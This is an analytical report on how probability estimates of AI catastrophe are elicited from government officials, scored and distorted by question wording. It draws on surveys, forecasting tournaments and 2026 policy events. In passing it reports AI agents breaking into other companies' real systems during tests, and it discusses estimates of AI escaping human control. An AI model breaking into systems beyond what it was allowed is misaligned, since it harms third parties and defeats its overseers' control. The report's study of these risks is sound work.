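# Eliciting catastrophe probability estimates from non-expert officials deciding on AI regulation

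## The decision, the number it needs and how such a number is scored

Probability elicitation means using a set procedure to get a person's numerical estimate of how likely an event is. Engineers and safety regulators use it for failures that are too rare to estimate from past cases, such as a dam collapse or a reactor accident. In AI regulation the event is a catastrophe, meaning harm above a stated threshold, which may be 50 deaths, 10 million deaths or the death of 10% of humanity, depending on who asks. The people who must act on the estimate are often officials, here meaning anyone with a say in government decisions on AI who is neither an AI specialist nor a trained forecaster.

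The US government intervened twice in June 2026 to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced systems, and the company switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, and was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

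An official in one of those offices can allow the release, delay it or restrict it to chosen customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that in tests the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people may use a model. It also objected that restricted access keeps the best tools from, among others, the people who defend computer systems, so delay carries some risk too. The announcement does not give a probability of catastrophe. The official needs at least two conditional forecasts (the probability of an event given that something else happens), one for a catastrophe if the model is released now and one for a catastrophe if it is delayed. If the two are nearly equal, delay adds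 little safety, even if the first is high.

### The September 2026 dispute over p(doom)

AI researchers had for years traded estimates of p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The practice came to public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the probability of human extinction at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

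The period attached to the 10% figure changed as it was repeated. Hubinger's window was ten years and Coxon's a little over four, but the summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave it as "this decade". Other well-known estimates refer to different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction, while the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and quotes Hinton's view that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Axios observed that 10% can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but that people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

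Congress heard it in the second way, at least at first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action within days, with proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, recalled on television that he had once asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and was told "10-20%", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Cruz also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with activist groups, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A senior Democrat on another committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually hurt a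 visitor's credibility. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". None of them had an obvious way to check whether 10% was too high or too low.

Bills then before Congress would make that gap matter more. One House bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and somebody would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be to qualify. The bills have moved slowly, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. In early December, the main national instrument was still a voluntary accord between the companies and the president, Democrats were about to take over Congress, and there was no consensus on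 a law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Four groups of people

Cruz is an official and Hubinger is an AI expert. Research on catastrophe estimates draws mostly on AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people whom researchers selected for top accuracy on short-run questions in earlier forecasting tournaments). Applying evidence about one group to another requires an argument.

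The gaps between them can be huge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants who were chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned side, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical side, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the participants were chosen this way, the figures should not be taken as typical of either group. Superforecasters also don't always expect less of AI than experts do, so no single correction turns one group's answers into another's. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

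Comparisons of accuracy are also easy to get wrong. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traced the much-repeated claim that the best amateur forecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% to an unpublished study, whose organisers had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. When similar methods were used for both groups, the lead shrank to 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

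Officials are the group we know least about. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on its standing AI panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The panel has no separate group for officials. A result about people with years of scored practice may have little bearing on a deputy secretary who has never had a forecast scored.

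### What a probability means when nothing has been counted

The probability that a new AI model leads to a catastrophe is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly one person, with the information she has, expects the event. Suppose an official can choose between two ways to win the same prize: she wins if the event happens, or she wins if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she finds the two offers equally attractive when 10 balls are red, her probability is 10%. Her probabilities should also be coherent. If she held 10% for the event and 95% for its absence, a bettor could sell her a set of wagers on which she would lose whatever happened. This requirement is weak enough that the expert at 20% and the sceptic at 0.12% can both meet it.

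A number at least commits the person giving it to a specific probability. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, noted at a June 2026 session described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that a hedge like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He named two properties of good forecasting, calibration and resolution.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. The most common calibration error is overconfidence, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. A well-calibrated forecaster may still lack resolution, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. For example, if 10 of 100 model releases lead to a serious security incident, a forecaster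 who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help an official decide which release to stop. Another forecaster says 40% for 20 of the releases, of which 8 go wrong, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 go wrong. He is equally well calibrated, and the official can use his forecasts to identify the riskier releases.

The first forecaster was quoting the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. The base rate is usually the sensible place to start, but it is hard to apply to AI catastrophes. No AI release has killed 10% of humanity, but a count of zero does not justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of thumb adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary harmless release to the record, so 100 harmless releases give a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one is catastrophic, and 1,000 give about 0.1%. The estimate therefore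 depends on what counts as a release. The rule also assumes that every release carries the same risk, when the worry is that the next model can do things its predecessors could not.

Small probabilities are hard to tell apart on the percentage scale, where 1% and 0.01% look close although one is a hundred times the other. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), separate them. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.20, 1% becomes −4.60 and 0.01% becomes −9.21. Log-odds also turn updating on evidence into addition. Suppose an incident occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, everyone who accepts that ratio should add ln 10, or 2.30, to their log-odds. The expert at 20% then moves to 71% and the sceptic at 0.12% moves to 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points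 to about 70.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. An official who gives a 10% chance of a security incident within a year scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if there is none and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if there is one. Across the 100 imaginary releases above, the forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09 and the one who sorts them averages 0.0675, a difference due entirely to resolution.

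The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same official it is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 without an incident and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 with one. The two rules part company on small probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
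| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.12% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.73 |

If a disaster happens, the Brier score rates someone who gave it a 0.12% chance barely worse than someone who gave it 1%. The logarithmic score separates the two clearly, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%. That seems better for catastrophes, though one rash answer can then outweigh a long record of forecasts.

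Under both rules, an official gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes p and reports r. Her expected Brier score is p(1−r)² + (1−p)r², which rearranges to (r−p)² + p(1−p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero when r = p. If she believes 10% and says 30% to get attention, her expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. The expected logarithmic penalty, −p ln r − (1−p) ln(1−r), is also smallest at r = p, the only point where its slope is zero. Other rules that look just as reasonable can reward misreporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be p + r(1−2p). For any belief below 50% that is smallest at r = 0, so an official who believed 10% would do best to report no risk.

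The argument assumes that she cares only about her score. Tetlock has remarked that high-status forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because the best they can do is tie, and that applies here.

### The event that never resolves

A score measures a person's forecasting skill only when she has answered many questions whose outcomes are known, and there are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe. The experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the century ends safely, the experts will have given that result 80% and the sceptics 99.88%. That favours the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25, which is weak evidence that their forecast was better. Even this evidence would take seventy-odd years to arrive, and the official has perhaps 30 days.

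Extinction also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. If it happens, nobody is left to apply the penalty, so forecasters can only be scored if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero gets the best score. With lower thresholds, such as the deaths of 50 people or even 10% of humanity, someone would be left to score the forecasts, but such events are still infrequent.

Researchers therefore test people and methods on questions that do resolve, and hope that skill carries over to the catastrophe question, which does not. How much of it carries over is uncertain at each stage between the question and the decision. The first stage is simply asking officials for an estimate, and the wording and response scale can shift their answers before they have thought about AI at all. Training may improve an official's calibration. A structured panel can break the catastrophe into steps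 and have its members estimate each one. Tournament records give some guide to whose estimates deserve weight, and a stated rule then combines the estimates. AI systems can now also produce forecasts or help a person make one. Whoever reports the resulting probability must also report how little evidence supports it. The official may believe the number, discount it or ignore it, and she still has to weigh it against the drawbacks of holding a model back.

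## What officials say when asked about AI catastrophe

Only one published survey appears to have asked people with government experience how probable an AI catastrophe is. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit national security think tank, released it on 2 September 2026 as *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The respondents were 111 people in and around the US national security establishment. According to IST's *AI Risk Barometer* project page, the physicist Arthur Compton inspired the survey. During the Manhattan Project, he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. IST likewise wanted respondents to put figures on how probable a catastrophe is and how much of that risk they would accept.

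### Who answered, and how

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. The 111 respondents completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview and most of the others online. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 for taking it.

Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The Executive Office includes the science policy office that joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Only 9%, or roughly nine people, had worked in the Commerce Department. One of the House bills would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development.

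Few of the respondents were officials without specialist knowledge of AI. Of the whole group, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Some were academics or technical experts who had never worked in government. IST published the catastrophe answers only for the whole group, so readers can't separate out the answers of serving officials without an AI background. The results may better reflect the views of the people such officials would consult than the views of the officials themselves.

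Respondents typed a percentage for the question on loss of control and chose from a list of ranges for the questions on catastrophe, extinction and acceptable risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't mention any practice questions or calibration training, and the answers to another question suggest that some respondents could have used them. Respondents had to name the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. (The median best guess was 2032.) The chance that such AI has arrived can't fall over time, so the three years must come in order. About one in six respondents gave an impossible order, including two who gave the years in reverse and 17 who mixed them up in some other way.

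### The answers

The 40% figure in the table comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and the other results come from the report.

| Question | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Own percentage | Median 33%; middle half 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
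| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | Range | 40% of respondents chose 5% or more; 26% chose 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Range | A majority chose less than 1% |
| Catastrophe risk that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | Range | 35% of respondents chose less than 1%; 26% chose 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to choose |

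The median answer was 33%, but respondents disagreed widely. Half of them put the probability that AI escapes human control below 15% or above 75%. Those two figures correspond to odds of 3 to 17 and 3 to 1, which differ by a factor of 17. The answers clustered towards the low and high ends, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median.

Most respondents also thought loss of control was far more probable than mass death. Someone who gives 33% to the first and 3% to the second must think that no more than one loss of control in eleven leads to 10 million deaths by 2050. Those answers are consistent, but how sensible they are depends on what "outside human control" means. The report describes the event only as AI operating outside human control, while IST's press release adds that there is "no way to regain it". In an incident that became public in July 2026, an autonomous OpenAI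 agent broke into another company's systems during a test. That might count under the first description but would not under the second. The report's appendices don't include the questionnaire, so a reader can't tell which description respondents saw.

### How 33% became a share of people

The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in its press release that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The report's landing page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, repeats the sentence. In the report itself, 33% is the median probability, so half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one.

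The share of a group that expects loss of control and the group's median probability for it are different quantities, and you can infer little about one from the other. If a third of the group is certain that AI will escape human control and everyone else is certain that it won't, 33% expect it but the median probability is 0%. If everyone instead gives a probability of 33%, the median is 33% but nobody expects it, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not. In the IST sample, the quartiles imply that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not. The press release could therefore be right by coincidence, but a slip is a much more likely explanation.

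This error can mislead officials. A deputy secretary who reads in the press release that one colleague in three expects AI to escape control may well conclude that the other two think it won't. Yet 87% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so most of the colleagues she assumes are unworried see a substantial risk. The press release also doesn't give her the probability she needs to decide whether to delay an AI release, and a count of believers can't replace it.

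At the launch event, the survey's lead author, Tkeshelashvili, overstated how likely respondents thought a loss of control was. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the median respondent thought this was twice as likely not to happen as to happen. A panellist at the same event said that 70% of respondents believed AI already increases the risk of biological weapons, but 33% believed that and another 37% expected it within two to three years. The headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) avoids the confusion by stating both how many officials gave the estimate and what probability they gave.

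### Risk above the accepted level

IST's most quotable result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who chose a range for both questions. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for the acceptable level, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower range for the risk. The 34 people at or above their acceptable level are 31% of the full sample. If the other 55 had answered both questions, the share could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%.

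IST dropped the restriction in the press release and wrote of "a majority of national security experts". The landing page is correct. A heading in the report's appendix goes further than the press release and has "most experts" placing the risk above their threshold, although only 45% did.

Even "at or above" is too strong. Someone who chose 1% to under 5% for both questions may think the risk is 1% and be willing to accept 4%, so her estimate would be below her limit. Only the 45% are clearly over their limit.

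It is also unclear how firmly respondents held these limits. When IST asked them to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 29% leaned towards speed and 32% towards safety, including 12% who strongly prioritised it. People who think the risk is already unacceptable would presumably lean towards safety, but the pooled results don't show whether they did. Some respondents (12%) set their limit at 20% or higher, which is a startling risk to accept when the event is the death of more than 10 million people. They may believe that the danger would be much the same if the United States held back and another country went ahead, but readers can't check this because the published results include no forecast for that scenario.

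Some respondents doubted that the government could act on a number, noting that no framework exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. Respondents also split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI.

### How far the sample can be trusted

Only 111 of the 350 people IST invited completed the survey. If all 111 answered the question on loss of control, about 97 of them, or 87%, gave 10% or more. The share among all 350 invitees is probably lower, because people who think AI catastrophe is a silly subject have less reason to spend 40 minutes on the survey. If the other 239 had all given less than 10%, the share would be 28%, though that extreme case is implausible.

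Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take a survey that asked about human extinction. He thought many of the questions took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. A sceptical colonel could have declined IST's emailed request for the same reason.

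The survey's sponsor may have added to this effect. The Future of Life Institute, which supported and partnered in the project, also hosts a public statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the sponsor altered any result, but an invitee who knew of the link and opposed such a ban had one more reason to ignore the survey.

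Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. IST's chief executive and a co-author are less careful in the report's foreword, where they write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample drawn from the same networks would have less random error but the same bias.

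The survey still has two strengths. It got answers from a group that the Forecasting Research Institute had found very difficult to reach, according to the institute's Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the report and spoke at its launch. IST also kept the answers confidential, so respondents could give a high or low number without having to defend it in public, as a senator on television must.

IST closed the survey on 15 July, shortly before several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, and well before the public argument over p(doom) in September. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have changed the results. If so, the figures would probably be higher now, but nobody has repeated the survey.

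The survey records opinions, so its results are not evidence for or against the 33% estimate. Several respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government can't test AI systems independently, so it depends on what the companies claim. A few rejected the terms of the questions, and one wrote that human-level AI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy".

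The survey is good evidence that dozens of experienced national security people, asked in confidence, see at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and that they disagree widely about how far above 10% it is. But it is poor evidence of what the typical American official thinks, and even worse evidence of how large the risk is.

### Other surveys of officials

Other surveys have covered more typical officials but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They asked about the direction of AI's effects, including its effect on the chance of a war between great powers, and 24% answered "don't know" to the question about war. If they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed and 30%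 said they would. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. A shift that large within about a year suggests that any single survey of officials' opinions goes out of date quickly.

National legislators and their staff have mostly answered questions about attitudes and policies. YouGov asked 108 British members of parliament about AI in May 2023, and 44% felt optimistic while only 23% felt they understood what it means for citizens and society (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of aides wanted regulation to combine federal and state rules. Members of a House subcommittee voiced fears of "destruction" when they met to discuss AI in April 2026, according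 to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) asked 85 senior congressional staff for something like a forecast of how likely Congress was to override state AI rules in 2026. A quarter thought it likely (38% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats). The most common answer was "somewhat unlikely", which is as vague as Tetlock's "distinct possibility".

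The nearest comparison for probabilities of catastrophe comes from AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Its 272 participants included people from government, but the researchers sought specialists in AI risk, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The participants estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

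The threshold was far lower than in the IST result, so the finding is less alarming by comparison than it sounds. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single very destructive hurricane can exceed. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up. But the study came closer to what an official needs in one respect, because the experts estimated every risk twice, once on current trends and once assuming that governments and companies take reasonable, cost-effective precautions. With the precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5.

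## How the wording and response scale change the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public twice how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and the first answer was about 600,000 times as large as the second. It had recruited 912 college graduates online as a comparison group for its 2022 tournament on existential risk. When the graduates answered with a percentage, their median was 2%, which looked unremarkable because it fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and experts (3%). For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts, and the graduates' 5% fell between those too.

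The Institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time showing them a list of ten events with the probability of each. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

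The AI estimate fell from −3.9 to −17.2 in log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, a drop that large would require evidence about 600,000 times as likely if humanity survives as if AI destroys it, but the graduates had learned nothing new about AI. Their view of how AI compares with other dangers changed much less. The AI median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

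### Anchoring, and who is prone to it

The usual explanation for why the response scale changes the answer is anchoring, the tendency of answers to drift towards the numbers in view. A percentage box makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely writes 1% or 2%. If the question shows the odds of dying by lightning for comparison, 1 in 50 looks enormous, and the same person writes 1 in several million. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

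The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from each. One could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages, or by keeping the odds format and listing only common events, such as a die landing on five. Karger described a partial test in which the Institute removed the least likely example from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability that remained, perhaps meaning only that the risk was as low as the list allowed.

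Neither median is a reliable guide to the risk, but the second is harder to defend. Suppose a graduate thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts' 3% is about right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Her probability should then be 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which is still about 900 times the second median.

Officials can have the same trouble with percentages. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, "maybe like 15%". This is one anecdote, and Karger was paraphrasing, but Khan's optimistic figure was five times the median of the tournament's experts.

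An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity below the tournament announcement, expected the format to matter less for the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% suggests that many of them use fractions of a percent without prompting. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect would still be serious. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude instead of six, the median would be about 1 in 260,000.

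By September 2024 the Institute had not tested the odds format with examples on either group. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on low-probability forecasts, and that some formats had given more accurate answers among the first few hundred participants. He didn't know whether later data would show the same, and the Institute does not appear to have published the results.

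The closest evidence on AI experts comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A random half estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach given levels. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away. With both groups combined, the 50% date was 2047 for "every task" but 2116 for all occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

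Wording affects AI researchers' answers even in their own field. But these questions were about dates, so they don't show how far a researcher's 3% would fall in an odds format. Most officials have neither a researcher's settled views nor a superforecaster's practice, so the graduates' answers are probably the better guide to how officials would respond. The national security survey in the previous section also asked for years at given probabilities, which drew earlier dates from researchers. Its median of 2032 for human-level AI might have been later if it had asked for probabilities at given years instead.

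### The event and the harm threshold

Many questions about AI catastrophe do not define the event. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces a much-cited example from the survey of AI researchers. Respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 38% of them gave that outcome at least 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But the "e.g." means the outcome covers anything a respondent considers as bad as extinction, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. With other wordings, Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents giving at least 10% was as high as 51.4%.

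Requiring the answers to add up to 100% prevents totals like the 110% that people can give when they answer two opposite questions separately. It may also introduce an error, because a respondent with no idea may put something in all five boxes, which gives extinction a share just because it is on the list.

The event an estimate refers to can also change when other people repeat it. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Forecasting specialists made this substitution, so it could also happen in a busy official's briefing note.

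A threshold defines the event more precisely. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) several versions of the catastrophe question in the survey's ninth wave. The table shows the experts' median answers.

| Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | not given | 62% | not given |
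| More than 10% of humanity dies, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050, the experts' answer falls from 62% to 2% when the threshold rises from 50 deaths or $100 billion to a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people). Either number could appear in a headline as the chance of an AI disaster. For the lower threshold, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public gave 35%, so the public is sometimes less alarmed than the specialists.

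The smaller threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, combines two very different amounts of harm. Elsewhere the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, about a thousandth of $100 billion. The panel most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Some of the 62% may therefore come from events that cause enormous financial damage but no deaths, so an official who wants to prevent deaths needs a separate estimate for each.

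The Delphi study of AI risk specialists in the previous section had an even looser threshold. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, it could be met by a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Two people could observe the same five years and disagree about whether such intangible impacts had occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by its end. Roughly 4% of people die in any five years, so respondents need to know whether those ordinary deaths count toward the 10% threshold.

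### Cause, deadline and condition

The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies from any cause by 2100, twice their figure for deaths caused by AI. The gap depends on what respondents count as caused by AI. If a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to make a virus, one respondent will blame AI and another the terrorist. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

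Listing causes can raise or lower the estimate. Some experiments suggest that an outcome seems more likely once people have read how it could happen. In others, people who learned the small probability of each path lowered their estimate of the total, even when the researchers had told them the total.

Changing the deadline can have a far larger effect. In the Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned side gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12% for the years to 2100. When the Institute asked about the next 1,000 years, they gave 40% and 30%. It had also widened the event to include a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the longer period doesn't explain all of the change. Still, much of the disagreement Rodriguez and Harris were discussing, which had seemed to be about whether AI is dangerous, turned out to be about when it would be.

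An official deciding on a delay of a few months needs the risk over a short period. If the yearly risk p stays constant for 75 years, the total risk P satisfies 1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* uses this formula to convert the tournament medians for AI extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. For comparison, the tolerated risk of failure for a single existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year. Globaia also notes that AI researchers' latest figure, 10%, cannot be converted because their survey sets no date.

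The LEAP medians allow a rough check on the assumption of constant risk. The unconditional medians imply a fairly steady yearly risk of about 0.06% to 0.09% across all three periods. If AI progress is rapid, the implied yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. Spreading the rapid-progress figure evenly over the century would therefore understate the risk in the years an official is most likely to be in office.

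In the table's slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. When a question doesn't specify a scenario, respondents have to judge for themselves how likely such possibilities are. Two experts might both estimate a 2% risk under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If those are the only two scenarios, and one expert thinks rapid progress is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 20% likely, their overall answers are 8.4% and 3.6%. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, even though they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

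### Why small probabilities become 1% or 50%

People tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that answers near the end of a scale have more room for error in one direction than the other, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low but almost 100 points too high, so random errors raise the average answer even if nobody is biased.

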